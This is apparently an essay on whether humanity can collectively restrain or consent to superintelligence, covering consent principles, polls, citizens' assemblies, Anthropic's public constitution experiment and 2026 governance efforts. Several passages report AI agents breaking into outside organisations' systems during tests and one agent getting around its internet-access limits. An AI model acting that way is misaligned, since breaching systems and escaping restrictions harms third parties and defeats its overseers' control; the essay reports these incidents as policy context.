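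The weak point of collective restraint is detecting violations. In November 2018 a journalist found records of a Chinese clinical trial in which the scientist He Jiankui had been trying to produce gene-edited babies. He Jiankui then announced that twin girls had already been born. Several colleagues had known and had not made it public. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but the girls will carry the changes all their lives. Researchers in many countries could have done what he did, and nearly all of them thought it was wrong or premature. The case is a strong example of the unilateralist's curse, although ambition seems to have played a part as well.

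In all three cases people could do without the thing they gave up, or soon had something nearly as good, and no government expected to lose a war by complying. Where a government does expect that, the record is worse. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

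These cases show that competition doesn't always win, but they don't refute a narrower version of Dafoe's argument. AI has some of the features that helped with the ozone layer. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. But outsiders can't tell what is running inside a data centre by looking at the building, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI if people want it mainly because it is more capable than a rival's.

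### What AI developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

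Two AI companies still paused some of their training after security incidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

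These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and survive. But each company was responding to its own accidents and decided for itself when to resume, so the pauses aren't examples of collective restraint. A company also has commercial reasons to fix a product that attacks other people's computers.

Employees and executives called for a more collective approach. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, staff at the leading companies appealed for a slower pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed giving independent evaluators full access inside the laboratories, setting up a common standards body among the companies, and negotiating an international agreement that includes China. Savage Minds' *AI as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, which is hostile to the whole industry, reports that about 1,400 engineers signed a joint petition,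 that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him. Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

In January Amodei called humanity's passage through this period inevitable and any substantial slowdown untenable. His September proposals are consistent with most of that, because he still wasn't offering to slow down alone. A company can let evaluators in regardless of what its rivals do, and Altman adopted that step too. The standards body and the international agreement depend on other people. They might also suit companies that are already ahead, since a rule that slows everyone down can protect a leader from newcomers. That is a reason for someone other than those companies to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

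Little had changed by November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds) was arriving. He said that how "humanity acts over the next year" would have great consequences, and that the industry should stop assuming superintelligence was inevitable. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Wang wanted the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions". The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models and the United States to negotiate a deal with China, so that society could "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". He added that this would mean taking power away from people like Wang.

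## Whose agreement does a change that affects everyone need?

If governments took power over AI away from people like Alexandr Wang, someone else would have to hold it. An old answer is that this power should belong to everyone the outcome affects. The maxim "what touches all must be approved by all" began as a Roman rule about people who shared the guardianship of a child, and Edward I of England cited it when he summoned a parliament in 1295. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, says democratic theorists have taken up the idea in recent decades because it matches a basic intuition about what democracy is for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly influence.

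### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

The modern all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that, taken strictly, the principle gives nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision.

Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river. Farmers downstream will lose their water if the dam is approved, but nothing will change for them if it is rejected. If only people affected by the actual result had a right to vote, nobody could know who was entitled to vote until after the count. We therefore have to include everyone whom any possible result might affect. The country could also have voted on something else, such as free electricity for its neighbours, and leaving that off the agenda is a decision too. Once we include everyone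 who might gain or lose from anything the country could decide, almost everyone on earth has a claim to vote.

Goodin accepted this conclusion in principle and looked for second-best arrangements in practice. The conclusion seems absurd for most decisions, since a town in Norway needn't ask anyone in Peru where to put a bus stop. It is much less absurd for a civilisational transformation, which by definition changes most people's lives. Even then, not everyone affected could vote, since nearly three in ten people alive are under 18 and future generations don't exist yet.

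Supporters of the principle also disagree about how much say each person should have. Some want everyone affected to have an equal chance of taking part, while others want influence to be proportional to what a person has at stake (*Future People, the All Affected Principle*). *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends the proportional version, with influence set separately for each decision. It seems fair that a translator who may lose her livelihood should have more say than a pensioner who may get a slightly better phone. But somebody would have to work out the stakes before the vote, and people disagree about AI largely because they disagree about whom it will affect and how.

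The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting rule. It fits existing countries better. Swiss shopkeepers near the border have no vote on French taxes, for example, even if those taxes bring them customers. The fit isn't perfect, because laws often bind people abroad who can't vote on them. The European Union's AI rules apply to foreign companies that sell there, and the philosopher Arash Abizadeh has argued that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out.

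Under the all-subjected principle, everyone would need a say in a worldwide ban on some kind of AI, because everyone would have to obey it. A government that lets its companies build the same AI would need no foreigner's agreement, because it gives no orders to anyone abroad, even if the AI put half the world's translators out of work. The principle ignores such effects, which are the main worry of people who object to how companies are developing AI.

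We can't hold a vote to choose between the two principles, because we would first have to know who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". In the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, rules that politicians had set beforehand let a French waiter living in Glasgow vote but not a Glaswegian living in London.

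AI could raise the question of who gets a vote even when all of humanity is included. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine that some digital minds come to count as persons and get one vote each. Anyone who could afford to make a million copies of a mind that agreed with them could then outvote a city. Societies would have to refuse equal votes to some persons, restrict the making of new ones, or let people buy elections.

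### How many have to say yes

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Treating both options alike is hard to justify when one of them is permanent, because voters who reject an irreversible change can still accept it later but can't undo it once they accept it.

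Suppose most people oppose some irreversible step, but opinion fluctuates, and an annual vote has a 5% chance of catching a temporary majority in favour. If the years are independent, the probability that the step passes at least once in thirty years is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79,

and once is enough. Many constitutions guard against this. An amendment in the United States needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between.

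In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general account of how many people should have to agree to a decision. The more people who have to agree, the less likely the decision is to harm people who didn't want it, but the longer it takes to reach. The best threshold minimizes the combined burden of that harm and the time spent deciding. A change that nobody can undo may do much more harm to those who lose, so it calls for a higher threshold.

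The strictest rule is to require everyone's agreement, which lets any one person block a change. In Poland's parliament, from 1652, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign governments found it cheap to bribe one to do so. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

A high threshold for agreement protects the default, meaning whatever happens if no agreement is reached, so people first need to settle what the default should be. If companies may build superintelligence unless two-thirds of humanity object, the threshold protects the companies, whereas requiring two-thirds to agree before anyone may build it protects everyone who would rather wait. At present, the people who want restrictions are the ones who have to get agreement.

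Governments also count votes by country. The United Nations has 193 member states, so 97 are a majority. On the UN's current population estimates, the 97 least populous have about 285 million people, or about 3.4% of the world's 8.3 billion. Even a two-thirds majority of 129 states can represent only about 9%. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have just over half of the world's people and could lose a vote by 186 to 7.

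The EU has a partial solution. Most decisions by its Council need the support of 55% of member states, together containing at least 65% of the EU's population. The same rule at the UN would require 107 states with about 5.4 billion people. China and India, with about 35% of the world's population, could nearly block a proposal on their own. The rule would still count the votes of governments, some of which have never let their people vote freely.

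### Risks that nobody agreed to

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without her consent wrongs her, even if the operation goes well. If imposing any risk required the same consent, nobody could drive, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Requiring actual consent from everyone affected would rule out many ordinary activities as well as building superintelligence.

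One alternative is to ask what people would agree to if they thought about it clearly. Doctors do this when a patient arrives unconscious. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", so it can't bind anyone the way a real promise does. Hypothetical agreement may still be evidence that a risk is reasonable, but for AI, what people would agree to differs from person to person.

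Suppose an AI project has a probability p of killing everyone at once, and would otherwise add g years to each life. Someone who expects to live another L years without it can expect (1 − p)(L + g) years with it. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should accept when

L < g(1 − p)/p.

If a change carries a 10% risk of immediate death and gives survivors five extra years, it raises life expectancy only for people with fewer than 45 years left. A 75-year-old who expects to live twelve more years would gain 3.3 expected years, while a student who expects to live sixty more would lose 1.5. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same facts if they reached opposite conclusions, even before considering their grandchildren, so there is no single choice that every rational person would agree to.

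A third approach is to judge a change by whether its terms are fair. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage can override this right. Driving roughly meets this standard, because pedestrians also travel by bus and eat food delivered by lorry.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn apply a similar idea to AI. They describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. They argue that, in fairness, she should get a corresponding share of the benefits if it goes well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which holds that policymakers should consider compensating people for a risk itself, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm, for instance because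 they would be dead.

Paying everyone in advance to accept a 1% risk of death would be impossible at ordinary prices. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes a 1% risk worth $130,000. Paying that to 8.3 billion people would cost about nine times what the world produces in a year. A poorer country would probably use a lower figure because incomes there are lower, so a child there would receive less for the same risk.

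So the money would have to come out of what AI later produces, and she would receive it only if the gamble succeeded. Investors accept similar terms, but they choose to invest. She would also be relying on people to keep a promise they made years earlier, when they might no longer need her cooperation.

Compensation doesn't always replace consent. A road authority can take a farmer's field without his consent if it pays him a fair price, but nobody may take his kidney that way. Risking everyone's life seems closer to taking the kidney, although a government that allows traffic or air pollution also accepts some deaths in exchange for other benefits.

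### People who can't wait

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would help cure diseases or end poverty, anyone who can block it can also keep those benefits from people who need them soon and never agreed to go without them.

In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which they had engineered to supply vitamin A, a nutrient many poor children lack. The Philippines approved it for farmers to grow in 2021, but a court withdrew the approval in 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace objected. The children who might have eaten the rice had no power to block the withdrawal, though people still dispute how much good it would have done.

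The stakes could be higher still for superintelligence, which Bostrom and colleagues think might soon lead to medicine that stops ageing from limiting how long people live. If so, someone who cares a great deal about her own or her parents' survival may judge a policy mainly by whether it is fast enough to save them. Bostrom and colleagues add that some people might prefer superintelligence to arrive only when they themselves are about to die, because its arrival could briefly raise everyone's risk of death.

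The complaint is a good reason not to give every objector a veto. It is a weaker reason to build superintelligence quickly, because narrower AI tools might find the treatment a cancer patient needs without endangering everybody else. People who are ill or poor also don't all want the same thing. A woman with a serious illness may want faster research for herself and a slower pace for her children's sake, and nobody can know that without asking her.

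### Twelve criteria for superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask what the prospect of superintelligence should make people care about more than they do now, whatever their politics, without trying to decide which values are right. For example, someone who gives equality little weight today might have reason to give it a bit more in a world of enormous wealth. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction to move in from any starting point, and they use it to derive twelve criteria.

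| Criterion | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Expeditious progress | A high chance of eventually reaching safe superintelligence, and useful products for people soon |
| AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and conditions in which builders use them |
| Conditional stabilisation | Drastic measures in time, such as worldwide surveillance, if failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe |
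| Non-turbulence | Political systems that keep order and adapt to change |
| Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone whom the transition puts at risk |
| Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny fraction of resources for aims that people oppose only because of the cost |
| Continuity | Enough stability for people to make deals, and no needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
| Mind crime prevention | As little mistreatment as possible of digital minds that can feel |
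| Population policy | Coordinated choices about creating new beings, so that they don't outgrow the resources or swamp elections |
| First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can rethink basic assumptions, judge well and understand the technology |
| Speed and decisiveness | The ability to decide fast and act worldwide, or to slow AI until slower procedures can cope |
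| Adaptability | Rules and norms that can change to fit new circumstances |

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of its output would give everyone alive $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, whether the people in charge are generous at all matters much more than whether they are very generous.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss consent as one of several principles that AI could undermine. If someone built a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was acceptable. They suggest counting her agreement only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own. They also wonder whether political participation might one day seem "quaint and perverse", if AI could identify what people wanted and human interference only made decisions worse.

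The twelve criteria add to what people already value, so someone who thinks consent is essential can accept them all and still require it, though this wouldn't always be easy. Governments could hardly get broad agreement from eight billion people while also acting fast, and somebody would have to choose who runs the worldwide surveillance. The speed and decisiveness criterion also allows an alternative, slowing AI until existing procedures can keep up, which conflicts much less with consent.

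A super-persuader is also a good reason to ask people before anyone builds one.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". About 71,000 people have signed the Statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand and adds that large changes to work and public life "require democratic support", so neither companies nor governments should impose them on their own. Its endorsers range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama.

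Both conditions must be met, so if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would stand. That respects people who would rather not live in a transformed world even if it didn't kill them, but it is also where the cancer patient's complaint is strongest.

Neither document specifies which public has to agree, what counts as "strong" buy-in, or who would judge. "Buy-in" is also vaguer than consent. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the press release for the Statement, criticises companies for going ahead without "broad public consent", which suggests that the organisers had something close to consent in mind. The vagueness probably helped people as different as Bannon and Rice to support the same text, but a government that had to apply it would need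 to settle these questions.

Opinion polls are the easiest evidence to collect. In 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 63% of Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligent AI. More recent results depend heavily on the wording. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely US voters in February whether they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly accepted that companies could develop it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. A ban with those conditions is hard to object to, and the institute was testing its own policy.

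In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

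Other polls covered AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. According to Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Stopping work on all powerful AI is a bigger step than banning superintelligence, but people also seem less keen on stopping when they can choose slowing down instead.

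The polls agree on the narrow question of pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults told the AP-NORC Center in late September that AI was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

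Whether most people support a technology can also depend on what they are asked. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. AI might narrowly win if people voted on whether it was good for them personally, but it would lose if they voted on whether it was good for society. Anyone measuring buy-in would have to specify which question people were answering.

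These polls show that companies don't have strong public buy-in for superintelligence in the United States today, but they don't establish what would count as buy-in. If 60% support in American polls were enough, US residents, who are about 4% of the world's population, would be agreeing on behalf of everyone else without having voted on it. A UN General Assembly resolution could pass with the support of governments that represent even fewer people.

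A voting rule like the EU's, which counts both countries and people, would come closer to satisfying the all-affected principle. People would have to agree or refuse before the change, because approval from people the change has produced is weak evidence that it was right. A citizens' assembly could show what a sample of people think after hearing the evidence, but its members can't consent for everyone else.

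Public support can also fall after a government has acted on it. If 70% of people agreed to lift the prohibition and a third of them later changed their minds, fewer than half would still be in favour. Voters can usually reverse a change in the law, but by the time they restored this prohibition, someone might already have built a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

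## What have attempts to decide about AI collectively achieved?

Collective attempts to decide about AI range from an online vote on how a chatbot should behave to a United Nations meeting with delegations from 163 countries. To judge what any of them achieved, we need to know who took part, what they had the power to decide, and what changed as a result. Organisers can usually say who took part, but they are much vaguer about what changed.

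### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland's handling of abortion gives us a benchmark for these attempts. The country had banned abortion in almost all circumstances, and a 1983 constitutional amendment prevented parliament from changing that. Most politicians preferred to avoid the subject. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, chosen largely at random, who study a question and give advice. A polling company recruited 99 people to match the population by age, sex, region and social class, and a judge chaired the meetings. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. In April 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason.

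The assembly could only advise. A parliamentary committee studied its report, parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of the two million people who voted chose to repeal the amendment. Doctors began providing abortions under a new law the following January.

The 99 members didn't need to consent on everyone's behalf, because only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution. Voters can also say no, as they did in March 2024, when 68% voted against an amendment on family and 74% against one on care. Both amendments grew out of a later assembly's proposals, which the government had reworded.

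### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and learns to prefer answers of that kind. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, let members of the public write a constitution and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

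A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. In this version, they could add their own statements after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, 275 were left.

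The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, and gave each statement s the score

P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s),

the probability that a random member of A agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for B. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution, so if both groups liked it equally, about 85% of each had to agree. Suppose 95% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement. If A is twice as large as B, 83% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.57 and the statement is left out.

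*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, finds the method promising but points out that it is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a group from being outvoted by a larger one, but does nothing for people in the minority within their own group. It also leaves out whatever the two groups dispute, where a collective decision would be most useful. The participants also didn't say what the model should do when two of their principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left that to the model and write that such trade-offs will need much more human input.

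The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid. To test whether these differences affected the model, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one using the public's constitution and the other using Anthropic's.

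| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful and harmless. None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles, and in 2025 *C3AI*, another paper on the method, noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

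A fairly representative sample of one country's adults changed how a model behaved. But the model was experimental, and Anthropic could decide whether to use any of the results. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the whole list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, who had consulted outside experts.

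The participants' power was also limited from the start. The researchers removed some statements as irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution can't by itself enable a model to report anything. That was a sensible reason to leave the statement out of the training. But the public might well want to decide whether AI systems should report crimes, and the procedure had no way to pass that question to anyone who could act on it.

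### Asking the world

In 2025 CIP launched a series called Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people at a time, recruited online in 50 to 70 countries, answer questions about AI. The first seven rounds had about 7,500 participants between them, according to Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*. (CIP's own summaries give totals of over 6,000 and over 10,000.)

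CIP has called the sample representative of the globe. Evan Hadfield, who works there, and Andrew Konya propose a score for claims of this kind:

1 − ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p is a group's share of the sample, q is its share of the world's population, and the sum covers all the groups. If half the world's people are women and a sample is 70% women, it scores 0.8, because a fifth of the places would have to go to men instead. Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continents, but only 0.60 for countries. When Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age all at once, the score fell to 0.34. That makes thousands of small groups, so even a perfectly chosen sample of a thousand would reach only about 0.79. But about two-thirds of the places went to the wrong groups, when roughly a fifth would have been unavoidable. The scores also don't take account of internet access,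 and everyone in the sample was online.

The answers can be hard to interpret too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. *Democracy and AI* (2025), also from the Collective Intelligence Project, found that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives. These are different opinions, because someone might trust a chatbot to explain her tax bill, and distrust the politician who sets the tax, without wanting the chatbot to set it. In the same review, only 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. A government that wanted to hand decisions to AI could cite the first of these figures in support, but not the last.

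CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It says governments on three continents also used them in advisory reports and in planning what to buy. That is some influence, but CIP is describing its own work and doesn't name a product or law that changed as a result. None of these organisations had agreed in advance to act on what people said.

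Citizens' assemblies on AI have had a similar problem. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the EU presidency, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. By then, negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act, in December 2023.

### Asked how, never whether

CIP and Anthropic asked people how AI should behave, which assumes that somebody will build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection in his newsletter, Obsolete, in November 2026. He calls exercises like Anthropic's little more than "market research" because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. He argues that a legitimate democratic process for a technology this transformative would begin by deciding whether to build it.

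Lovely was responding to Dario Amodei, who had just denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and said his writing constantly argued that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. Lovely collected some of Amodei's other remarks. In a podcast in February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that he was open to some kind of oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, and that this would be "the work of years". He worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

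Amodei's worry is reasonable and a good argument for involving several governments, but he has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as next year. If both estimates are right, democratic oversight will begin after the most important decision has been made. An agreement to slow down, which Amodei called for in September, might allow enough time to establish oversight first, but only if rival companies and governments joined it.

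Lovely also claims that no public would choose to build AI that replaces its own labour. Polls suggest that most Americans would refuse superintelligence, but people in much of Asia are more excited about AI, and nobody knows how they would vote after hearing the arguments. His main point doesn't depend on this prediction, because people can be entitled to decide something even if we can't tell what they will choose.

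Anthropic could have asked its thousand participants whether to stop developing AI, and it could have obeyed them, but its competitors would have carried on. Only a government can give the public the power to refuse on everyone's behalf.

### Geneva: nearly every country, and no vote

The widest attempt so far is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both the Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI but aren't supposed to prescribe policies. The panel published its first report in time for the Dialogue's first session in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026).

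More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended the two-day UN dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives a lower figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Many of these countries have no large AI company, and the meeting gave them a rare chance to discuss AI with countries that do. The chairs' summary reflects their concerns by calling for investment in computing power and skills, so that developing countries can help to shape AI instead of only using it.

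The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the sessions as opportunities to share priorities, experiences and practices. The delegates had nothing to vote on. The sessions were followed by the chairs' summary and a date for the next session, in New York in May 2027.

The UN now has a panel on AI and a regular meeting to receive its reports, but unlike the ozone treaty, this arrangement has no agreed aim or binding votes. Governments find those hardest to accept. The panel and meeting could still be useful if governments ever wanted the other two, because setting up a scientific body that most countries trust takes years.

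### Washington and Beijing

Two governments can act faster than the 193 members of the United Nations. In September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue.

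The channel would be useful because AI agents can act across borders. Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

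Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen two days later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the one Xi and Joe Biden reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But because the two accounts differ so much, it is hard to hold either side to the agreement.

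Together the two governments represent about a fifth of the world's people, and China's has never faced a competitive national election. Neither consulted its own public or anyone else's. Their talks also don't address the race to develop AI. Bessent said before the meeting that the two countries would keep competing for supremacy in AI while managing its risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks could prevent a war that neither country wants, which would be valuable, but they don't let humanity decide how fast AI develops.

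### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

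CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies set when they met again on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

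The accord's deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the company chooses the auditor and writes the standards, and its own board reviews the result. A company that released a model after an auditor reported it was unsafe would be breaking a promise, but not the law. That could change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

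An elected president signed the accord, so the American public had some indirect part in it. But the people who settled its details were mostly those whose behaviour it was supposed to restrain. They agreed on how to build AI without discussing whether to build it.

### What the European Union can enforce

The EU's AI Act is a binding law, passed by the European Parliament in 2024 by 523 votes to 46 and also approved by the member states' governments. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can test a model, restrict access to it in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

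In August the Commission first wrote to all the major AI companies to ask how they keep their models safe and how they use outside experts to test them. All of them replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, asking how many there had been, which had taken place in Europe, and what the companies had changed since.

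Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies must report such incidents and had done so, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Press reports in October had already described the Commission as investigating both companies, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

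Three months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still asking questions, but companies have a legal duty to answer them. Nobody in Geneva could compel companies to answer. Companies based in California must also follow the rules if they want customers in Europe.

The EU's parliament has also decided whether people there should have one kind of AI system at all. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, deploy or use AI systems there that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). So Lovely's objection is true of the companies' consultations but not of every collective decision about AI.

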